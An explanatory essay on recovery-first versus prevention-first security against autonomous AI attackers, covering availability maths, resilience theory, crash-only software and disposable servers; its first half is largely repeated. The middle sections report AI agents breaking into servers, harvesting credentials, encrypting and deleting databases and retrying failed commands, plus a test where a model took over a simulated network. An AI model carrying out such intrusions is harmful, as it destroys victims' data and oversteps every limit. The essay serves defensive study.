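# Fast recovery versus prevention as a defence against autonomous AI attackers

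## What does it mean to design for recovery, and how do AI attackers change the problem?

Recovery-first design in computer security assumes that attackers will sometimes get in, and aims to make the return to a good state fast, routine and inexpensive. The older and more familiar approach, hardening, makes break-ins less likely or slower by removing flaws, limiting what each account may do and separating the parts of a network. Almost every organisation does some of both, and people mostly disagree about which to spend additional time on.

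That disagreement grew sharper in 2026. Security companies began to publish accounts of intrusions in which an AI model had carried out most of the steps, and in July there was an intrusion by AI agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion with little or no human direction. Some engineers think defenders can't reliably prevent break-ins by such attackers, so they should get good at wiping and restoring systems. Others answer that hardening still stops most attacks, and that an attacker can break into a restored system again if it still has the same vulnerability.

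### A small shop and its defences

Take an online shop that sells bicycle parts and has one web server and one database of customers and orders. The owner manages both through an account at a hosting company, and a program copies the database to separate storage every hour. An attacker could encrypt the database and demand a ransom, or copy the customer list and sell it.

Prevention covers everything that keeps an attack from succeeding. Hardening is the engineering part of prevention, such as installing security updates, closing the database to the open internet, and giving the web server a password that lets it add orders but not delete them. Teaching an employee to recognise a fake invoice is also prevention, but not hardening. Detection means noticing an intruder, for instance through an alert when someone logs in to the database at four in the morning.

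To recover from a break-in, a system's owner shuts the intruder out, rebuilds the server, loads a good copy of the database, changes the passwords and reopens. The basic unit of recovery is the reset, which is any action that returns a component to a known state, such as a restart, a rebuild or a change of credentials. To get rid of an intruder, the owner needs a clean state to return to, meaning a saved state that contains nothing the intruder left behind.

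In most businesses all this is an emergency procedure that someone wrote down once. A recovery-first owner would rebuild the web server every night whether or not anyone had attacked it, so that the rebuild after a break-in is the same job as the one last Tuesday. (The "DIE triad", for distributed, immutable and ephemeral, is one slogan for systems of this kind.)

### What faster repair is worth

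The usual argument for working on repair comes from reliability engineering. Availability is the fraction of time for which a system works:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system works before something breaks. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to fix. Suppose the shop runs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, between failures, and each failure takes ten hours to fix.

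| | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Hours closed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 h | 10 h | 99.01% | about 87 |
| Repair ten times faster | 1,000 h | 1 h | 99.90% | about 9 |
| Failures ten times rarer | 10,000 h | 10 h | 99.90% | about 9 |

The two improvements have exactly the same effect, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by MTTF gives 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTTF), which depends only on the ratio of the two times. But the owner may find it much easier to cut a ten-hour repair to one hour by scripting and practising it than to find and remove nine tenths of the causes of failure, some of which nobody has discovered yet.

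This works well for dead disks, but an attacker creates two problems. The formula counts only hours, so a thief who quietly copies the customer list doesn't reduce availability. It also assumes that failures keep arriving at the same average rate after a repair, but an attacker who entered through a flaw that the restored server still has can return at once. After the first incident, the relevant number therefore changes from 1,000 hours to the re-entry time, which is how long the attacker needs to regain control after a reset. If re-entry and the fast new repair each take an hour, the shop is open half the time.

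Averages also don't show whether an owner could withstand a single bad week, so recovery plans set two limits. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest interruption the owner will accept, such as four hours if customers would leave for good after that. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent data she will accept losing, measured in time. If she copies her data hourly and receives five orders an hour, an RPO of one hour means she would have to reconstruct at most five orders from emails and payment records.

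Dwell time, the time an attacker spends inside before being detected, can make both figures unachievable. Suppose the intruder got in two weeks before the alert and planted a hidden administrator account in the database on the first day. Every hourly copy since then contains that account. The newest copy that is certainly clean is fourteen days old, and restoring it loses 1,680 orders unless the owner can separate legitimate records from the attacker's changes. The time spent separating them counts against the four hours.

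In TechRadar's *AI is breaking the prevention first mindset*, the chief strategy officer of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, describes the same gap in larger firms. Executives expect recovery within hours, based on their dashboards. In real incidents, backups are often incomplete or untested, and staff hesitate to restore systems for fear of reinfection. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but this observation does not make backup products look good.

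### Anticipation and resilience

The choice between preventing harm and recovering from it is older than computer security. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a well-known account of it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies deal with risk. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear and to learn from them.

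Wildavsky objected that anticipation uses resources on particular predicted dangers, many of which never arrive, and leaves less for the dangers nobody predicted. Resilience relies on general resources, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity, that people can use for whatever need comes up. He thought anticipation should come first where people can predict the danger well and know an effective remedy, but that those conditions were rarer than regulators supposed.

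On the shop's server, a published flaw with a free update meets both conditions, so there's no good reason to wait for an attack and then recover. A flaw that nobody has found yet meets neither condition. The analogy needs some care, though, because Wildavsky mostly had in mind hazards such as nuclear accidents, which don't adapt to the defender's plans. An attacker who knows the shop relies on its backups can attack them first.

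"Resilience" has since come to mean several things, and David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, separated four of them in a 2015 paper. The first is rebound, as when the shop reopens after the attack. The second is robustness, the ability to absorb a disturbance and carry on, which is largely what hardening gives the shop. The third is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when events go beyond the plan. For example, if the owner loses the hosting account itself, she might take orders by telephone for a week. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the ability to keep changing over many years as the software, suppliers and attackers change.

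Recovery-first design is mainly about rebound. A seller of "resilience" may mean any of the four, and official definitions don't narrow it down much. Citron and Eichensehr's *Resilience for a Digital Age* quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. That definition puts Wildavsky's two opposites inside one term. The two law professors see an advantage in resilience because it depends relatively little on the kind of threat. The shop's practised rebuild helps as much after a flood at the data centre as after a ransomware attack.

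### What an AI attacker adds

Speed gets the most attention. The security company CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his site MalwareTech, that defenders have to fit everything from the first alert to containment into those 29 minutes. If a company needs 30 minutes to isolate a machine and lock the stolen accounts, the average intruder will have moved on before then, even if the company detects the intrusion within a millisecond.

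These figures show that a defence that relied on people reading alerts and then holding a meeting was already too slow. They don't measure the effect of AI, because human operators still mostly carry out the stage they cover by hand, according to Hutchins. The times in CrowdStrike's graph, which starts in 2021, were also falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The evidence on AI attackers themselves is a small number of cases, nearly all of them described by companies that sell security products. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud-security company Sysdig, reported in *JADEPUFFER* what he assesses to be the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered a machine through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. It searched the machine for passwords and keys,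 then attacked a separate production server that held a company's databases and configuration settings. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items on that server, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. The agent had generated the encryption key at random, displayed it once and kept no copy, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

Clark counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code that the agent sent during the operation. When a login failed, the agent sent a correction 31 seconds later that fixed the actual cause. He infers the model's role from behaviour like this and from the comments throughout the code, which explained why each target was worth attacking. People rarely annotate throwaway commands that way. He could not see the instructions someone had given the model.

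Someone had given it instructions. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reported Clark's later clarification that a person had also set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. This may explain where the database password came from, which Clark's own report leaves unknown. So the attack was autonomous from the break-in onwards, after fairly ordinary preparation by a person.

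The division of labour was different in the second case. In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of schools in the United Kingdom. The attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*. Coker (2026) reported in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that the attackers also took financial data. The most detailed account is Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, which the security company Bitdefender published in November.

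Baciu bases his argument on timing. Across nine retries of failed commands, the next attempt came after 40 to 101 seconds, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a one-word change. A person typing would need longer for the rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. He infers that a person chose each next step while a model handled the retries. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, and he says it can't tell which model was involved, or whether someone was copying text between the model and the victim's network. On that evidence, 3AM is a hybrid and doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous attacker. It is still relevant to recovery because the commands included calls to the schools' backup software.

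An AI attacker can also work in parallel. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days from one server and reached 48 systems. VULONE is another security vendor, and "reached" could mean anything from slight to extensive access.

People disagree more about cost. Clark says such an attack costs as much as running the agent, or close to nothing if the agent runs on a stolen account. Hutchins uses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. At $2,500 to $12,500 an attempt, he calculates a cost of roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people instead. His figure looks low because the network had no active defenders. But the success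 rate was still rising with the spending limit when the test ended, newer models have since come out, and attackers who steal computing time don't pay list prices. I would not design a defence that relies on attacks staying as expensive as Hutchins estimates.

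## What does it mean to design for recovery, and how do AI attackers change the problem?

Recovery-first design is an approach to computer security in which engineers assume that attackers will sometimes get in. They therefore try to make the return to a good state fast, routine and cheap. Hardening, the older and more familiar approach, means making break-ins less likely or slower by removing flaws, limiting what each account may do and separating the parts of a network. Almost every organisation does some of each, and the disagreement is mostly about which to work on next.

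That disagreement grew sharper in 2026. Security companies began to publish accounts of intrusions in which an AI model had carried out most of the steps, and in July AI agents carried out an intrusion at the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion with little or no human direction. Some engineers think nobody can reliably keep such attackers out, so defenders should get good at wiping and restoring systems. Others answer that hardening still stops most attacks, and that an attacker can get back into a restored system if the original vulnerability is still there.

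### A small shop and its defences

Take an online shop that sells bicycle parts. It has one web server and one database of customers and orders. The owner manages both through an account at a hosting company, and a program copies the database to separate storage every hour. An attacker who wants money could encrypt the shop's data with ransomware and demand payment to unlock it, or copy the customer list and sell it.

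Prevention covers everything that keeps an attack from succeeding. Hardening is the engineering part. For example, the owner of an online shop installs security updates, closes the database to the open internet, and gives the web server a password that lets it add orders but not delete them. Teaching an employee to recognise a fake invoice is also prevention, but not hardening. Detection means noticing an intruder, for instance through an alert when someone logs in to the database at four in the morning.

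To recover after a break-in, the owner shuts the intruder out, rebuilds the server, loads a good copy of the database, changes the passwords and puts the system back into service. The basic step is the reset, which is any action that returns a component to a known state, such as a restart, a rebuild or a change of credentials. To remove an intruder, the owner needs a clean state to return to, meaning a saved state that contains nothing the attacker left behind.

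In most businesses all this is an emergency procedure that someone wrote down once. A recovery-first owner would rebuild the web server every night whether or not anyone had attacked it, so that the rebuild after a break-in is the same job as the one last Tuesday. (The "DIE triad", for distributed, immutable and ephemeral, is one slogan for systems of this kind.)

### What faster repair is worth

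The usual argument for working on repair comes from reliability engineering. Availability is the fraction of time for which a system works:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system works before something breaks, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to fix. Suppose the shop runs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, between failures, and each failure takes ten hours to fix.

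| | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Hours closed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 h | 10 h | 99.01% | about 87 |
| Repair ten times faster | 1,000 h | 1 h | 99.90% | about 9 |
| Failures ten times rarer | 10,000 h | 10 h | 99.90% | about 9 |

The two improvements raise availability by the same amount. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by MTTF gives 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTTF), so availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. But the owner may find it much easier to cut a ten-hour repair to one hour, by scripting and practising it, than to find and remove nine tenths of the causes of failure, some of which nobody has discovered yet.

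This formula works well for disk failures but has two problems with attackers. It counts only hours, so a thief who quietly copies the customer list doesn't affect availability. It also assumes that failures keep arriving at the same average rate after a repair, but an attacker can return at once if the restored server still has the flaw they used to get in. After the first incident, availability depends on the re-entry time, which is how long the attacker needs to regain control after a reset. If re-entry and the fast new repair each take an hour, the shop is open half the time.

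Averages also don't show how much an owner can bear in a single bad week, so recovery plans use two limits. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest interruption the owner will accept, such as four hours if customers would go elsewhere for good after that. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that she will accept losing. With hourly copies and five orders an hour, an RPO of one hour means she may have to reconstruct about five orders from emails and payment records.

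Dwell time, the time an attacker spends inside before anyone detects them, can invalidate both figures. Suppose the intruder planted a hidden administrator account in the database on the day they got in, two weeks before the alert. Every hourly copy since then contains that account. The newest copy that is certainly clean is fourteen days old, and restoring it loses 1,680 orders unless the owner can separate legitimate records from the attacker's changes. The time spent separating them counts towards the four hours.

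In TechRadar's *AI is breaking the prevention first mindset*, the chief strategy officer of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, describes a similar gap in larger firms. Executives expect recovery to take hours because that is what their dashboards indicate. In real incidents, the backups are often incomplete or untested, and staff hesitate to restore systems because they fear reinfection. Halcyon has a commercial interest in the subject, although this observation does not make backup products look good.

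### Anticipation and resilience

The choice between preventing harm and recovering from it is older than computer security. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a well-known distinction between the two strategies in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies deal with risk. He defined anticipation as predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear and to learn from them.

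Wildavsky objected that anticipation spends resources on particular predicted dangers, many of which never occur, and leaves less for the unexpected ones that do. Resilience relies on general resources, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity, that people can use for whatever need arises. He still thought anticipation should take priority where people can predict the danger well and know an effective remedy.

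A published flaw in the shop's server that has a free update meets both conditions, so there's no good reason to leave it unpatched and rely on recovery. A flaw that nobody has found yet meets neither. The analogy needs care because Wildavsky mostly had in mind hazards such as nuclear accidents, which don't adapt to the defender's plans. An attacker who knows that the shop relies on its backups can attack the backups first.

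"Resilience" has since taken on several meanings. David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, distinguished four in a 2015 paper. The first is rebound, as when the shop reopens after the attack. The second is robustness, the ability to absorb a disturbance and carry on, which in the shop's case is largely what hardening provides. The third is graceful extensibility, the ability to adapt when events go beyond what the plan covered. For example, if the owner loses the hosting account, she might take orders by telephone for a week. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the ability to keep changing over many years as the software, suppliers and attackers change.

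Recovery-first design is mainly about rebound. A seller of "resilience" may mean any of the four, and official definitions are just as broad. *Resilience for a Digital Age*, by the law professors Citron and Eichensehr, quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. That definition includes both of Wildavsky's opposites. Citron and Eichensehr also argue that resilience depends relatively little on the kind of threat, an advantage Wildavsky would have recognised. The shop's practised rebuild helps just as much after a flood at the data centre as after a ransomware attack.

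### What an AI attacker adds

Speed gets the most attention. The security company CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, discusses these figures in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his site MalwareTech. He points out that defenders have to fit everything from the first alert to containment into those 29 minutes. If a company needs 30 minutes to isolate a machine and lock the stolen accounts, the average intruder will already have reached another machine or a more powerful account, even if the detection system reacted in a millisecond.

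These numbers show that a defence that relies on people reading alerts and then holding a meeting was already too slow, but they don't measure the effect of AI. According to Hutchins, human operators still carry out this stage mostly by hand, and the times in CrowdStrike's graph, which starts in 2021, were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The evidence on AI attackers themselves is a small number of cases, nearly all reported by companies that sell security products. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes in *JADEPUFFER* what he assesses to be the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. It searched that machine for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate production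 server that held a company's databases and configuration settings. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. It had generated the encryption key at random, displayed it once and kept no copy, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying the ransom.

Clark counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code that the agent sent during the operation. When one login failed, the agent sent a correction 31 seconds later that fixed the cause. Clark infers the model's role from behaviour like this and from comments in the code explaining why each target was worth attacking, since people rarely annotate throwaway commands that way. He could not see the model's instructions.

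A person did more than give instructions. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's clarification that a person also set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. That may explain the database password, whose origin is unknown in Clark's own report. So a person prepared the attack in a fairly ordinary way, and it was autonomous from the break-in onwards.

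People did more of the work in the second case. In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation attacked a group of schools in the United Kingdom. The attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines (Ofonagoro, 2026, *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*). They also took financial data (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*). The security company Bitdefender published the first-hand account, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, in November.

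Baciu infers from the timing of the commands that a person chose each next step while a model handled the retries. Across nine retries of failed commands, the next attempt came after 40 to 101 seconds, and a complete rewrite came as quickly as a minor change. A person typing would need longer for the rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, and Baciu says it can't tell which model was involved, or whether someone was copying text between the model and the victim's network. On that evidence, 3AM is a hybrid and doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous attacker. It still matters for recovery because one of its commands called the backup software.

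An AI attacker can also work in parallel. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations from one server in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. VULONE is another security vendor, and "reached" could mean a lot or very little.

People disagree more about cost. Clark says such an attack costs as much as running an agent, and close to nothing if the agent runs on a stolen account. Hutchins bases his estimate on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. At $2,500 to $12,500 an attempt, he gets roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, which is enough for a criminal to hire several people. The network had no active defenders, so attacking a real one might cost more. But the success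 rate was still rising with the spending limit when the test ended, newer models have since come out, and attackers who steal computing time don't pay list prices. Defenders would be unwise to count on attacks staying that expensive.

When attacks take little effort, the shop can expect more of them. If it faces one serious attempt a week, each with a one-in-fifty chance of success, it will have about one break-in a year. If agents raise that to ten attempts a week, the owner can expect about ten break-ins a year. To keep the same availability, she must either repair ten times faster or reduce the chance of success to one in five hundred. This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which isn't quite true. If the server has no flaw that the agents know how to use, the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Clark and Baciu both stress that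 the techniques they saw were familiar, and Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation hold best against familiar techniques.

AI attackers can also be persistent. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the JADEPUFFER operator returned to the same Langflow server, through the same flaw, within three weeks of the first report. This time the agent brought a program that encrypts about 180 kinds of file, including trained AI models. When delivery failed, the agent went through six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds until one worked. The case also shows how an RPO fails in practice. A backup restores only the last clean snapshot, which for a model in development may be weeks or months old, and Sysdig estimates that redoing the lost work costs $75,000 to $500,000 per model.

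The return is weaker evidence about resets than it looks, because nobody had patched the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) notes that the flaw had been in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. Clark's first report mentions planted text and a "jail" that logged the agent's files, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy the researchers had left open on purpose. It is unknown how the agent would have fared against a server that had been both reset and patched.

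### Worms did this first

Hutchins objects that autonomous attacks are nothing new. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human control. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. Language models are slow compared with these worms because each step has to wait for the model to produce text. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), the security company Expel reacts to the JADEPUFFER report with similar calm.

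Hutchins is plainly right about raw speed, but the comparison with worms is weaker on adaptation. A worm carries a fixed set of techniques and stops when they all fail. The JADEPUFFER agent met failures nobody had scripted for and wrote something new, which used to need a person. Hutchins answers that the routes through most company networks are so alike that a simple script could follow them, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they succeed often enough by hand. That is believable for badly kept networks, but less clear for well-kept ones, where the usual routes are shut and the attacker has to look for something else.

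Worms also show that re-entry is an old problem. WannaCry is still circulating, so it can reinfect an old, unpatched machine that its owner restores and connects to the internet, with no AI involved. An adaptive attacker makes a difference when the owner has closed the first hole, because it starts searching for a second.

### Three positions

Halcyon's strategist argues in TechRadar that AI has shortened the time between break-in and damage so much that recovering quickly now matters more than perfect prevention. Hutchins argues for hardening on the grounds that attackers of every kind still depend on known techniques, and a measure that blocks a technique works however fast the attacker moves. The argument for combining the two, which fits Citron and Eichensehr's view of resilience as a complement to other strategies, is that hardening keeps break-ins rare enough for recovery to cope with,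 while recovery deals with the ones that hardening misses.

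## How do crash-only services and disposable servers work?

Engineers developed most of the methods behind recovery-first design to cope with ordinary bugs. In the early 2000s, researchers on a project called Recovery-Oriented Computing assumed that crashes, hangs and operator mistakes were inevitable and worked on recovering from them quickly. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, explain why. Programs were growing faster than programmers could reduce the number of bugs per line, so the total number of bugs kept rising. But many failures were transient, and a restart cleared them. Restarting also returns a program to its starting state, which its developers understand and test best.

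They preferred repair time as a measure partly because anyone can check it. Confirming how rarely a modern hardware component fails would take many years of running it, but a customer can crash a system and time its recovery in an afternoon.

### Software that stops only by crashing

Crash-only software has no orderly shutdown, so the only way to stop it is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. Candea and Fox (2003) argue in *Crash-Only Software* that crashes will happen anyway, so every program needs a way to recover from them. A separate shutdown procedure therefore adds code and bugs. It also didn't save time in their informal test, where an orderly restart of Windows XP took 61 seconds and a restart after a crash took 48.

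Orderly shutdown exists mainly to let programs run faster. Writing to disk is slow, so many programs hold recent changes in memory and save them later. A sudden crash loses whatever they haven't saved. Candea and Fox accept slower software so that a crash loses nothing important. They also expect recovery code to become more reliable, because a crash-only system runs it at every start. In most systems, that code runs rarely and is hard to test.

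The off switch for a crash-only program is outside the program. The operating system kills the process, or someone turns off the virtual machine, and none of the program's own code has to run. Candea and Fox wanted this so that a hung program couldn't block its own shutdown. The same switch works on a program an intruder controls, as long as the intruder doesn't also control the system that operates the switch.

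### A request whose component crashes

Suppose the owner has rebuilt the bicycle shop as a crash-only service, and a customer clicks "view basket". The steps below follow a shopping-cart example in Candea and Fox's paper.

1. The web front end passes on the request with everything another program needs to answer it, including the customer's identity and a time after which the answer is no longer useful. It also marks the request as idempotent, which means that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once.
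2. A small basket component receives the request. It keeps no important data of its own. The contents of the basket are in a session store, a separate program for short-lived data.
3. The basket component crashes. The front end gets no reply within the time limit and reports the failure to a recovery agent, whose job is to restart components.
4. The agent kills the component, even though it is probably dead already, and starts a fresh copy. Killing it twice does no harm and makes sure that the old copy is really off.
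5. The front end has meanwhile received an estimate of the waiting time, perhaps half a second. It then sends the same request again, and the fresh copy reads the basket from the store and replies.

If the component is back before the request times out, the customer sees a slightly slow page. Otherwise, the front end sends the browser a retry time.

A request to view a shopping basket can be repeated safely, but repeating a payment request could charge the customer twice. Candea and Fox suggest numbering the requests so that the payment component can ignore duplicates, or wrapping the payment in a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. If neither is possible, the system has to undo the first attempt, compensate for it, such as by issuing a refund, or accept the inconsistency.

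A component can also crash while it holds something that others need, such as the exclusive right to change the stock record for the last pair of pedals. Crash-only systems grant such rights as leases, which expire after a set time unless the holder renews them. A crashed component can't renew its lease, so another component can sell the pedals once the lease expires.

Crash-only services can recover quickly only if the stores that hold their data do too. If the session store takes ten minutes to recover, the services that need it have to wait. Candea and Fox cite the original design of the Postgres database as an example of fast recovery. It never overwrites old data and adds each change to the end of a log, so after a crash it only has to mark the unfinished transactions as aborted, which takes almost no time.

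### What the microreboot experiment found

A microreboot restarts one component while the rest of the application keeps running. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) measured how much this helps. Companies were unwilling to share their applications, so the researchers converted a university's imitation of eBay into a crash-only version called eBid and had 500 simulated customers use it at once.

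They then broke it in as many ways as they could, by making tasks wait for each other forever, starting infinite loops, leaking memory, corrupting internal tables and flipping bits in the running program. They found no published study of failures in real systems of this type, so they chose the faults on the advice of colleagues in industry.

A recovery manager restarted the smallest suspect component first. If that didn't fix the problem, it restarted larger and larger parts, up to the operating system, and finally called a human. It also called a human when the same failure kept recurring, to avoid restarting forever.

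| | Restart of components | Restart of the whole server process |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 0.4 to 0.8 s | 19 s |
| Failed requests per recovery, average of three faults | 78 | 3,917 |
| Service during recovery | most functions available | none |

Part of the difference in failed requests arose because this run kept customers' sessions in the server process, so a full restart erased them and more requests failed afterwards. Storing the sessions on separate machines would have preserved them, but it raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds, a difference too small for a person to notice. An earlier test in Candea and Fox's *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* found a smaller but still large benefit, with 65% fewer failed requests.

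The most useful result for security is that the manager could be wrong 98% of the time and leave customers no worse off than a full restart would. Forty-nine pointless microreboots followed by one useful one would cause 3,900 failed requests (50 × 78), slightly fewer than a single full restart. Intrusion alarms are often wrong too. If a restart disrupts this little, a defender can restart a component on weak suspicion without waiting for an investigation, although that destroys any evidence in its memory.

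Restarts did much less for bad data. When the researchers inserted a wrong but valid-looking value, for example by swapping two users' IDs, a restart usually got the service running again, but someone then had to repair the database by hand. Candea and colleagues admit that the more data an application keeps outside itself, the less a restart cleans up. The hidden administrator account in the shop's database is stored outside the application, so it would survive any number of microreboots. Removing it would require restoring the data separately.

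### Where crash-only design doesn't fit

Candea and Fox did not offer their design as a defence against intruders. Their 2003 proposal excludes data errors and "Byzantine" failures, in which components behave in arbitrary ways, including malicious ones. They suggest that engineers could handle those separately, for instance by running three copies of a component and using the majority result. That works for random faults but does little against an attacker who knows a flaw that all three copies share.

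They also expected that some applications would never fit the design. It suits the short, independent requests that most websites handle, but is awkward for a calculation that runs for a week.

Fraser (2006), in *Software Fault Isolation*, was more sceptical. He liked the idea of using microreboots after a deliberate compromise, because a defender could restore a program without knowing what the attacker had done. But the requirements were so unusual that he found it hard to imagine applying them to much existing software. Few older programs have any of the features of a crash-only program: many small parts that communicate only through messages, requests that can all be repeated, resources held on lease, and an outside database for all critical data.

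He tried to add one of these properties to a toy C program with a single data structure. He put the critical data in a region of memory that the rest of the program couldn't overwrite, rather than in a database. The data survived restarts, but a restart in the middle of an update could leave it half changed, so he needed another mechanism to keep it consistent. The experiment suggests that conversion is possible but takes real work for each program.

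### From signed image to scheduled destruction

Disposable infrastructure applies the same idea to whole servers. It demands less of the programmers, because the program has to keep its data elsewhere but doesn't have to consist of tiny restartable parts. *The DIE Triad*, a website with a set of tests for such systems, covers most of the practices involved. In the bicycle shop they would fit together like this:

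1. **Build.** An automated build server assembles an image, which is a complete template for a server's disk, with the operating system, the shop's program and the latest updates. The owner destroys the build server after each build, so that an intruder can't wait there for the next one.
2. **Sign.** The build system adds a cryptographic signature to the image. The signature shows where the image came from and that nobody has altered it since.
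3. **Start.** The hosting platform checks the signature and blocks any image that lacks a valid one. It then starts a web server from the image and gives it passwords that soon expire.
4. **Run without changes.** Nobody logs in to the server to fix things. Orders go to the database. If a file on the server changes anyway, a monitoring program raises an alarm and the platform replaces the server.
5. **Replace.** To install an update, the owner builds a new image, starts new servers beside the old ones, moves the customers over and destroys the old servers.
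6. **Destroy on schedule.** The platform also destroys each server after a fixed time when nothing seems wrong, and starts a replacement from the current image. The website's target is a replacement in under five minutes.

The signature is no guarantee of quality. If the image contains a flaw, so does every server built from it.

### Rotate, repave, repair

In 2016 Justin Smith, then at the cloud-software company Pivotal, turned these practices into a security programme. In VMware's *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*, he argues that a long, quiet intrusion needs time, stolen credentials and software with known flaws. He proposes that companies take away all three by rotating credentials every few minutes or hours, repaving (rebuilding every server and application from a known good state) every few hours, and repairing flaws within hours of an update becoming available.

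Most companies did the opposite. Smith describes a typical firm that takes two months to approve each new version of its software. After one small setback and a wait for an installation date, a version released in January is in use about six months later. Until then, an attacker can exploit the flaws in the old version. Smith said at a conference that year that "to get safer, you have to go faster", according to *Cloud Foundry's Security Strategy*.

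The third R, repair, is hardening, and it would have closed the flaw that JADEPUFFER used twice. Citing the three Rs in favour of recovery over prevention leaves out this step.

Smith says he is biased towards Pivotal's products. He also says that they did not yet rebuild frequently by default and that automated credential rotation was still in development, so he was partly describing a plan. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that didn't sell the platform, rated the approach "Assess" in *The three Rs of security* (2018), its label for ideas worth exploring before a company commits to them. How short the intervals need to be depends on the attacker's speed, and Smith gives no calculation for his "few hours".

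### The DIE triad

Security courses traditionally teach three goals, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sounil Yu, a security strategist, proposed a second triad of design properties that make those goals less pressing. If a service is distributed over many machines, losing one hardly affects availability. If servers are immutable, every change is a bad sign, so nobody has to judge whether it is legitimate. If something is ephemeral, its secrecy soon stops mattering. Yu's example is a login code that expires after 30 seconds, which he could show to an audience with little risk.

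He uses cloud engineering's distinction between pets and cattle to explain where this applies. Pets are named systems that their owners repair when something goes wrong, while cattle are numbered systems that their owners replace. Cattle should follow the DIE properties, and pets still need conventional protection. He recommends tracking how long each machine has been running, because a disposable server that nobody destroys gradually becomes a pet. TechTarget's *Experts say CIA security triad needs a DIE model upgrade* (2020) reports that he admits nobody can test resilience directly, so machine age serves as a proxy that is easy to measure.

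The scheme is weakest at protecting confidentiality. Unlike a login code that expires after 30 seconds, a customer's home address remains valuable to an attacker however briefly the server that handled it existed. Yu accepts that customer data is a "pet", meaning something that has to be protected because it can't simply be replaced.

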